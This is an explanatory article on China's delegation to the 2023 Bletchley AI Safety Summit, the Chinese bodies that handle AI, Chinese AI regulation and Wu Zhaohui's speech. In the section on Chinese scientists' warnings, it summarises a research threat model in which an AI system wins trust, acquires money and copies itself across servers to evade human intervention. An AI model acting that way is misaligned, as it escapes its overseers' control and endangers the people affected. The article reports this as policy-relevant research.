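# China's delegation to the 2023 AI Safety Summit and its signature of the Bletchley Declaration

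## The summit at Bletchley Park and who makes AI policy in China

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an estate north of London. Ministers and officials met executives of AI companies, academics and civil society groups. On the opening day Britain published the Bletchley Declaration, a short statement in the name of 28 countries and the European Union that the most advanced AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China were both among the 28 (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023). China's inclusion drew attention because the two governments were in open conflict over the technology. On 17 October, Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid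 Tech Rivalry* called the agreement "a rare move". A photograph published with NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) shows US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department administers those limits, listening to Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who led the Chinese delegation.

### What Britain wanted from the summit

The UK government had published five objectives on 4 September 2023:

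1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, such as evaluating what models can do and developing standards;
5. a demonstration of how safe development would allow people everywhere to benefit from AI.

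Governments could go a long way towards the first two objectives by agreeing on a text. Britain's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), credited the declaration with establishing agreement on the risks and a way forward for collaboration. China's presence also mattered most for these two objectives. Without China, which had several large AI developers, an understanding of risk would have been shared only among allies. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank valued China's participation because it gave governments "a common language with which to discuss shared interests".

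Britain deliberately kept the agenda narrow. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it limited attendance to about 100 participants and discussion to two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as a model helping somebody carry out a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. Britain acknowledged that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were serious problems, but left them to domestic policy and to existing forums such as the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima process.

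The term "frontier AI" was new in 2023. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models" whose abilities might severely threaten public safety. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) Britain instead defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system that could perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in ...". In autumn 2023 that meant large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard. According to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, the image generator DALL·E 3 fell outside the definition because it could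 not perform enough different tasks. Britain left room to consider narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as might arise in biology.

A definition based on rank changes as the technology advances, so the models that worried ministers in 2023 fell behind the frontier long ago. It also leaves open whose models count. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writing in The Wire China in November 2023, placed Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance among the world's leaders in generative AI. China's leaders seem to have been less confident. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan describes them as alarmed by the gap between Chinese and American models after ChatGPT's debut.

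### The legal weight of a declaration

International lawyers distinguish treaties from political commitments, and a document's title does not settle which it is. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal advisory committee of the Organization of American States, defines a treaty as a written agreement governed by international law and a political commitment as an agreement whose force is "exclusively political or moral". Some governments distinguish the two by what the participants intended, others by the agreement's subject, text and context, regardless of intent. The evidence is mostly the same under both approaches: the verbs, the closing clauses, the circumstances and what the participants do afterwards.

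The Bletchley Declaration's title and text indicate that it is a political commitment rather than a treaty. "Declaration" is one of the titles that Hollis associates with political commitments. The text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has none of the clauses that treaties commonly have on consent to be bound, entry into force, amendment, withdrawal and the settlement of disputes. Its governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the word "shall", the usual mark of a treaty obligation, does not appear. The text also lacks a sentence expressly ruling out legal force, which Hollis recommends as good practice, but this omission hardly matters given the other evidence.

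British procedure also distinguishes between treaties and non-binding instruments. Under the rules in the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, ministers must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely. Ministers need not notify Parliament of a non-binding instrument. In this case, the government gave Parliament a written statement on 9 November, a week after the summit ended.

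China "signed" the declaration in the sense that it agreed to the text and Britain published it with China's name on the list of countries. The published text has no signatures, only that list, headed "The countries represented were", to which Britain added a note when New Zealand joined in October 2024. In its press release, Britain described countries as "endorsing" the declaration but also quoted Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan on an agreement "signed by attendees".

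Signing the Bletchley Declaration reveals little by itself about a government's policy, because a government can sign a non-binding agreement without changing any rules at home. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on technology governance, notes that such agreements have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes it easier to attract participants. But governments do sometimes refuse to sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal survey that classes the declarations of the whole summit series as soft law (norms without legal force), records that the United States and Britain, the host at Bletchley, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Signing can therefore be a political choice, and China's signature at Bletchley is at least evidence that Beijing found the text acceptable and saw some use in being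 associated with it.

### The Chinese bodies that handle AI

No single body in Beijing was in charge of AI in 2023. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes ministries and agencies competing to have their policies adopted higher up. Two of them, with quite different jobs, matter most for the Bletchley episode.

The Ministry of Science and Technology, which led the delegation, plans and promotes research. It had a large part in drafting the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the national strategy that set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. An expert committee attached to the ministry issued principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, including that humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. These were guidance, and the ministry did not co-sign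 the binding rules that followed in 2021 and 2022. A reorganisation announced in March 2023 moved the ministry further towards strategy. The Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission and assigned the ministry to run its office. According to Sheehan's later guide, people in China now liken the ministry to the White House's science policy office.

The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces the binding rules on AI. It is both a state regulator and the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which puts it close to the top leadership. Its original job is controlling online content, and that work led it to AI. According to Sheehan's guide, there is little sign that its officials have much experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign governments. It does have some role in foreign policy on AI, though. Triolo reports that the Cyberspace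 Administration and the science ministry together drafted the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that China launched on 18 October 2023.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, and Reuters reported before the summit that its representatives would accompany Wu. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) deals with AI in manufacturing and commerce and co-signed the rules of 2021 and 2022. It also supervises a research academy that has worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration on AI governance. Sheehan also names the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which the leadership apparently assigned to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. Beijing never announced that role, and Sheehan warns that outsiders can only partly see how these bodies divide the work. Their overlap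 was plain in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risk. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists all five bodies on the Chinese side, along with the party's foreign affairs office.

The science ministry led China's delegation to Bletchley, which suited a meeting about where the technology was heading. The ministry funds and plans AI research, but the power to make Chinese companies test or withdraw a model lay mainly with another agency.

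As a vice minister, Wu could speak for the Chinese government at Bletchley and deliver a position that others had cleared, but he was not one of the people who set national policy. The table in Wikipedia's *Civil Service of the People's Republic of China* puts vice ministers on the fourth level of officials, below national leaders, sub-national leaders and full ministers. Ministers and the chairs of the main commissions sit on the State Council, the rough equivalent of a cabinet, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) explains; vice ministers do not. Wu therefore ranked a step below Donelan and Raimondo, who were both cabinet members, and much further below Vice President Kamala Harris, who came to London for the summit. His rank was closer to that of a British junior minister than a secretary of state. China sent a more senior official, Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the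 party's Politburo, to the Paris summit in 2025.

### Chinese rules on content and a summit about capabilities

China came to Bletchley with more binding AI regulation than most of the other countries there, having introduced it one application at a time. The first major regulation, from December 2021, covered the recommendation algorithms that decide what users see in news and video apps. Party leaders feared that these algorithms were weakening their hold on public debate, and the regulation required providers to "actively transmit positive energy". It came to address other concerns too, protecting delivery workers scheduled by algorithms and forbidding excessive price discrimination. The second, which the Cyberspace Administration finished in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, covered "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic images, audio, video and text.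 It prohibits fake news and requires conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public.

The regulator soon judged those rules too narrow for chatbots. In April 2023 it published a draft that would have required providers to ensure that both training data and output were "true and accurate", a standard that no developer of language models could reliably meet. Chinese companies and scholars debated the draft in public. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect in August 2023. Sheehan calls it significantly less restrictive than the draft, but its main focus stayed the same. The scholars Zou and Zhang describe the measures as aimed at the risks of services open to the public, particularly risks to "information content safety and security".

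The summit grew out of Britain's worry that AI might help somebody make a pathogen, or that operators might lose control of a system. Chinese regulators mostly checked chatbots' answers for false or politically unacceptable content. In the weeks after the summit, Triolo contrasted China's attention to training data and output with the American concern about malicious actors getting hold of advanced models. He added that the argument about humans losing control of AI had been largely confined to the United States and a few other developed countries. China already regulated several of the problems that Britain had left to other forums, including misinformation and discrimination.

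Chinese law required developers of algorithms that could influence public opinion to file details with a government registry, including the sources of their training data, and to carry out a security self-assessment. Britain had no comparable requirements for frontier models and was asking companies to act voluntarily. But China had built its compulsory system for checking models to catch politically sensitive content rather than assistance with weapons.

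Chinese policy already had some place for the summit's concerns. Xi Jinping had said in 2018 that China must ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and the expert committee's principles of 2019 and norms of 2021 also addressed control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so its use in an official document can cover both censors' and engineers' concerns. But these were general principles, and the binding rules of 2023 did not turn them into tests for dangerous capabilities. Regulators moved in that direction only after Bletchley. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes a broad framework for AI governance and safety that they released in September 2024. A second version, which bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published in 2025, discusses extreme risks at length, including the loss of human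 control.

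## From invitation to acceptance, June to October 2023

Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023, as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak visited Washington for talks with President Joe Biden. China had no obvious place in the plan. According to the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, Sunak would stress in Washington the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" developing an international framework for AI. The release mentions China once, in a statement that Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China.

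Downing Street at first said only that it would invite like-minded countries. Senior Conservative MPs soon urged Sunak to invite China too, The Independent reported, but he kept to the narrower plan for at least another month. On 4 July, MPs on the Commons Liaison Committee asked whether the summit would be open to all nations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is. Sunak replied that it would bring together people who were thinking about AI "in a similar way", and that talking first with like-minded countries was "a sensible thing". He also said that an AI equivalent of the agency was a long way off, according to LBC's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* (2023).

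Some experts thought Britain might not get a second chance to include China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, summarises a discussion held before the summit. Several participants pointed out that the OECD and the G7 were likely to leave China out of their talks, that China's AI policy might be open to influence only for a while, and that Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western governments had started writing without it. One participant did not think Britain should invite China.

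On 10 August Sunak appointed two representatives to prepare the summit, Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note published the same day by the law firm Akin Gump, lists China's participation among the open questions; Britain had not yet settled the date or the guest list either. Later in August the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, welcomed reports that China would be invited. Clifford later said that the government decided "early on" that a conversation about AI governance would not be credible without at least inviting China. He worked on the summit for only about ten weeks before it began, so "early on" probably means August rather than June.

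### Half a summit

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. In early September, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan opened the formal pre-summit engagement led by Black and Clifford, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Relations with China were by then under strain because it had emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing.

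In mid-September the Guardian reported that Downing Street had already sent the invitation but that Sunak was considering letting Chinese officials attend only the first of the two days. In response, experts quoted by the state-run Global Times warned that Britain's conduct made it hard for China to take the British government seriously. The state-owned China Daily blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the goodwill from Cleverly's trip in its 18 September editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Britain did keep some of the second day for "like-minded" participants, though China's science ministry said that Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting that day (The Japan Times, 2023).

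Cleverly, the foreign secretary, publicly confirmed the invitation on 19 September. In a statement carried in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's dangers "if we exclude one of the leading nations". The Chinese embassy in London could not immediately say whether anyone would attend.

### Clifford's account of the talks

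Clifford described the negotiations in *Matt Clifford*, a March 2024 interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. Clifford and other members of the summit teams had spent time in Beijing, where they sought out officials, companies and academics. Relations over technology were tense, and the British expected China to be hard to persuade, but Clifford said it was "much more pushing on an open door". Both companies and the government wanted to have the conversation, and Beijing was keen for Chinese academics and some Chinese companies to attend too. If Clifford remembers this correctly, the two representatives had less persuading to do than the public uncertainty suggested.

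The Chinese vocabulary surprised Clifford too. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the hosts gave a presentation on AI risk that covered autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help) and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Clifford thought the list closely resembled something from the online forum of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Schneider found this unsurprising and called the Chinese discussion "very much downstream" of the Western one. Clifford did not know how much of the resemblance came from influence. The presentation also came from researchers, so it is weak evidence that officials at the science ministry or the Cyberspace Administration thought about AI in these terms.

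Clifford also explained why Britain might want China at only part of the summit. The organisers wanted both a truly global agreement, which they always expected to be thin, and closer cooperation among Western countries, which could go much further. The declaration was part of the global effort, and Clifford believed that even this was possible only because China felt "very behind" in AI at the time. He doubted that Britain could have got as much by May 2024.

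This is one negotiator's memory of a success, and Clifford's account of the Beijing talks mentions no bargaining over wording. Some of the drafting schedule leaked. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg on a draft dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to attendees. It already included a warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and a passage on systems that might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control. British officials wanted to finish the wording by 25 October. Milligan and Deutsch did not say which governments had the draft. If China had it, its officials had about two weeks before the summit opened to object to the word "catastrophic".

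According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees*, the Financial Times reported in the same week that China intended to send a representative, though it was unclear in what capacity. On 26 October, a day after the deadline for the text, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden confirmed on BBC radio that China had accepted the invitation. "We do expect them to come", he said, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), but he added that the government would wait to see who turned up. Sunak was also uncertain that afternoon.

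The invitation had angered some in Sunak's party. Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, wrote to him on 26 October that she was "deeply disturbed" by it and that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak answered critics in a speech the same day, saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reports both). Truss's objection would have been stronger against a treaty than against a text with no binding obligations.

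### The October chip controls

While Britain was finishing the text, the United States made it harder for China to build frontier AI. Developers train large models on thousands of connected specialised chips, the best of which came from the American company Nvidia. The US government had first restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Those rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department closed that loophole by dropping the connection-speed test. It also tightened controls on resale and on chipmaking equipment.

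China's foreign ministry protested that the United States was violating the principles of competition and a market economy (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The restrictions mattered because China had no equal substitute. In March 2024, Clifford thought Huawei's chips were catching up faster than people had expected but were still nowhere near Nvidia's H100.

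The timing was awkward for Britain, which was asking Beijing to cooperate on the safety of a technology that Britain's closest ally was trying to withhold from China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment published on 30 October, still described China's attendance as uncertain. Beijing seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute, particularly because of the new controls. But China did not withdraw and directed its protest at Washington.

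### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October, one day after the latest American chip controls, President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Chatham House read the initiative's opposition to barriers and coercive measures as an apparent reference to the American restrictions. That opposition was probably aimed at the whole policy of restrictions, by then a year old, and not just the latest controls, since two government bodies are unlikely to have drafted the document overnight.

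The text has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. China (2025) submitted both the Chinese and English versions to a UN commission on science and technology, and the two versions differ in a few places. The introduction warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and security and to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". "Secure" again translates *anquan*, so the phrase is Xi's 2018 formula with fairness added.

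The first proposal is that AI should serve human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change. The second, on sovereignty, is that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems". This proposal turned the concerns behind China's rules on online content into a principle of foreign policy. The third is that countries should work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal groups, and that they, especially major powers, should be prudent about military AI.

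The dispute with Washington is clearest in the fourth proposal, although it does not name the United States. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and to share knowledge and make AI technologies available as open source. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese version twice describes such obstruction as malicious (*eyi*), a word that the English omits. In July, Sunak had described a summit restricted to like-minded countries, which would have been easy to portray as one of these exclusive groups.

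The fifth proposal is the closest to Britain's agenda. It calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter or looser management depending on the level and type of risk. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, allow others to review, monitor and trace them, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The text does not specify what would count as high risk, who would run the tests or what should happen to a system that failed.

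Three shorter proposals cover privacy, discrimination and ethical review. Another is to make decisions by consensus, gradually and with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would leave each government plenty of room to regulate as it liked. The tenth is to encourage the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

The last proposal would give developing countries more representation and a larger voice in AI governance, and help them close the gaps in technology and the capacity to govern it. China also supports discussions within the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI". Sunak had told MPs in July that such an institution was far off. China would be included in a UN body by right, without needing an invitation from the British as it did for Bletchley.

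Britain's two main concerns, misuse and loss of control, both appear in the Initiative, but only as general principles, with nothing specific about frontier models, biological weapons or catastrophe. But Xi had launched the Initiative personally, so human control and risk testing were already part of China's public position at the highest level when Wu travelled to Britain.

### Warnings from Chinese scientists

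Several prominent Chinese scientists went much further in the last week of October. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The paper first appeared on 24 October as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, according to a notice of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2023). Four of its 24 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Xue chaired the expert committee behind the science ministry's 2019 AI principles.

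Their argument about control is clearest in the revised version, which *Science* published in May 2024. Developers train a system with a reward signal that only roughly captures what they want, on data that never covers every situation, so even a careful developer may produce a system with goals nobody intended. A capable enough system could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. Companies and governments might also hand over decisions willingly, because checking an AI's work is expensive and their competitors have stopped doing it. Bengio and colleagues thought the results could include human extinction.

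The paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It urged governments to require developers to register frontier systems, report incidents and give outside auditors deep access to their models. It also urged governments to be ready to halt development when a system shows worrying capabilities. Chinese law already required a registry and self-assessments, but these dealt mainly with algorithms' influence on the public.

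A shorter statement followed on 31 October, the day before the summit. It came out of a meeting that Yao and Zhang had convened earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement's 19 signatories recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain "red lines". The other signatories based in China were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, where Clifford had heard the familiar list of risks.

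In the English version, the signatories said they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses *jiang* ("will") instead of "may". Whether or not anyone intended the difference, the scientists had not toned down their warning for Chinese readers.

It is not known whether officials approved any of this in advance. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found the paper surprising because Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. He told Henshall that he "wouldn't be surprised" if the Chinese co-authors had cleared it with officials beforehand, but he offered no evidence. Neither the paper nor the Ditchley statement mentions any government endorsement.

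Some evidence suggests that Beijing at least did not mind. The signatories held senior posts at leading Chinese institutions, one of them had advised the science ministry on this subject, and Clifford found the government keen to have its academics at Bletchley. The signatories do not seem to have suffered for signing either. In 2026, Yao and Zhang signed another declaration from the same series of meetings, and their employer, Tsinghua University, publicised it in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This is compatible with prior approval, but also with officials leaving eminent scientists alone.

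The scientists may have influenced the government more than they represented it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety body, to a small group of scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s. It counts the attendance of leading Chinese figures at Bletchley as one of the steps towards the body's creation.

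## Wu Zhaohui's delegation and his speech on 1 November

Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese government's delegation, was an AI researcher. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Zhejiang University in 1993, taught there and became its president in 2015. Much of his research was on "cyborg intelligence", which combines the abilities of brains and computers. He had joined the government less than a year before the summit. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2022) dates his appointment as vice minister to 5 December 2022. His official biography, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *WU Zhaohui* (2024), lists him as an alternate (non-voting) member of the Communist Party's Central Committee in both of its terms since 2017.

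On 9 June 2023, two days after Britain announced its summit, Wu gave a keynote speech at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, whose presentation on AI risk later surprised Clifford. A Chinese newspaper's account of the speech, translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, is mostly about economic change. Wu said ChatGPT had hastened the arrival of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected the technology to disrupt content production and other intellectual work, and to transform search and advertising. He suggested that whoever had the advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might command future development.

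Wu mentioned "superintelligence" as one of the new forms of intelligence that might come from combining biological and machine abilities. The Chinese text introduces this prospect with *youwang*, a word for things that people hope will happen, so Wu seems to have been looking forward to superintelligence more than worrying about it. The English translation reads like a warning because it adds a "but" that is not in the Chinese, saying that these forms create value "but also become increasingly disruptive". Wu closed with a call for international cooperation and "open sharing" in the face of "opportunities and challenges". The newspaper reported no warning from him about misuse or loss of control.

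Wu stayed at the ministry for five months after Bletchley. In March 2024 he spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing run by a State Council research centre. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) records that he covered the state of AI in China, technical trends and a "community with a shared future" for the age of intelligence. Much of his speech described government support for research and for the use of AI in industry. On 11 April the State Council moved him to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, as a vice president, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2024). He has held that post since, and the academy describes it as ministerial-level, a step above vice minister, so the trip to Bletchley does not appear to have hurt his career.

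### The other Chinese participants

The UK government's list of attendees, updated on 31 October, gives organisations but no personal names. It includes China among the governments and lists four other Chinese organisations separately: the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI under academia and civil society, and Alibaba and Tencent under companies. These four were not part of Wu's delegation and could not commit the Chinese government to anything, though the academy was close to the government because the State Council appoints its vice presidents.

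Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together, had wanted China at the summit. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, went to Bletchley, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*. Concordia's staff later told the Carnegie Council, a New York organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, that Chinese specialists followed Western work on AI safety daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about Chinese work. They hoped to fill that gap with a survey in English, which they thought especially important while people in Britain were debating whether to involve China. But Concordia released the survey on 23 October, more than a month after Cleverly had confirmed China's invitation, so the published version came too late for that debate.

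Triolo reported in The Wire China that China's Alibaba and Tencent sent regional managers, while the main American, Canadian and British companies sent chief executives or other very senior people, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Britain also invited Baidu, which made China's best-known equivalent of ChatGPT, but Baidu did not come. Triolo thought the company had probably not received clear guidance from Chinese officials. He was almost certain that Britain had not invited Huawei, ByteDance or the start-up 01.AI, either because of political sensitivities or because the organisers did not know the Chinese industry well enough.

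Britain's list is consistent with this, since it includes Alibaba and Tencent but not Baidu. But Triolo is guessing about why Baidu was absent, and his explanation is hard to reconcile with Clifford's recollection that Beijing was keen for some Chinese companies to attend. Officials may have approved of attendance in general without telling each company what it could say or sign.

### The opening plenary

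Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, sharing the stage with Donelan and Raimondo. Donelan spoke first and told the delegates that "this is no time to bury our heads in the sand", according to the published text of her speech (Donelan, 2023, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Raimondo announced that the United States would set up an AI safety institute. She acknowledged that nations were competing vigorously but said that "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems" (Hall and Ray, 2023, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*).

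A reporter for Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also heard from Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission. Hogarth worried that people's ability to build advanced systems would outpace their ability to manage the risks. Jourová called the choice between present and future harms "a false debate".

Washington may not have wanted Wu there, even though Raimondo appeared beside him. On the eve of the summit, Jane Hartley, the American ambassador in London, told Reuters, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US", in a story carried by NDTV. Donelan, by contrast, called the Chinese officials' decision to attend a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW.

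### What Wu said

The English quotations from Wu's speech vary, though they come from an official translation provided at the event. Coulter and Sandle, reporting for Reuters, quote him as offering to contribute to an international mechanism "with global participation in governance framework". Concordia's version of the same sentence has "broad participation", and NBC DFW has "a governance framework based on wide consensus". The general meaning is clear enough, but a single English word is weak evidence of what Wu said in Chinese.

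Reporters quoted only extracts, so the exact order of the speech is also uncertain. Concordia's summary and Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) both give risk management, the representation of developing countries and the offer to join an international mechanism in that order.

Wu said that leaps in technology would bring benefits, but that a lack of transparency and other problems would pose "challenges in ethics", according to Data Center Dynamics. He presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which was then two weeks old. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reports him as saying that China pursued a "people-centred approach" to AI that should benefit everyone, provided that it also protected "social security". The matching phrase in the Chinese text of the Initiative, the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform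 Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), is *shehui anquan*. It means the safety or security of society, which could include public order, rather than pensions and benefits, as a British reader might assume.

RTHK quotes Wu as recommending that countries use AI itself to prevent risks, set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and keep AI under human control. He then said that relations between countries should rest on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit. He said all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, and that they should share knowledge about it and make the technology publicly available as open source.

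Wu also asked for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) adds that he connected this with closing the digital gap between countries. He ended by saying China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to help build an international mechanism. He said the purpose was "a community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase Xi Jinping uses for China's foreign policy as a whole. Xinhua reported that the delegation also promoted three of Xi's broader programmes, the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives.

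Most of this came from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), often almost word for word:

| Subject | Wu's speech, as reported in English | The Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "people-centred approach" | "people-centered approach" |
| Testing | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" | the same words |
| Human control | "AI always remains under human control" | the same words, as a duty of those who develop AI |
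| Equal rights | "regardless of their size and scale" | "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" |
| Open source | available "on open source terms" | available "under open-source terms" |
| Obstruction by other countries | no reported mention | opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" |
| International body | "an international mechanism" | an "international institution", discussed within the United Nations |

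The last two rows show where Wu seems to have departed from the text. Both changes made the speech easier for his hosts to accept. A "mechanism" is vaguer than an institution under the United Nations, and the word could cover a series of summits that started in Britain. Neither Xinhua nor the Western reporters mention Wu bringing up the United Nations, but their reports contain only extracts, so he may have done so.

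### Frontier risk

Wu said little that applied specifically to frontier AI. In Hall and Ray's summary, he called for collaboration to mitigate the potential unintended harms of frontier models, but the passages reporters quoted do not contain the word "frontier" or mention biological weapons or catastrophe. In this respect the speech was milder than the declaration China endorsed the same day.

His recommendations on testing and human control came closest to Britain's concerns. A testing system based on risk levels could check whether a model helps people to make weapons, but Chinese regulators were still testing mainly for unacceptable content. According to Concordia, a Chinese standards committee had released a draft guide to security reviews of generative AI on 11 October. Reviewers would manually check 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% of which had to pass, and then the model's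 answers to 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of which had to pass. The committee's list of 31 risks included discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and content that violated "socialist core values". Concordia thought regulators could later apply similar methods to frontier risks if they wanted to.

Wu's ministry had just addressed human control more concretely than his speech did. In October the science ministry and nine other departments finalised trial rules on ethics reviews for scientific research, to take effect on 1 December. The rules required independent experts to review certain kinds of AI before development began, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that posed risks to safety or health. Concordia noted that this could cover a broad range of systems and that Chinese regulation rarely reached into the research stage. The rules left much to the reviewers'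 judgement and did not set out tests for dangerous capabilities, but they gave officials a way to intervene before anyone had built a system. Wu could have presented them to the summit as a Chinese contribution, but no report of his speech mentions them.

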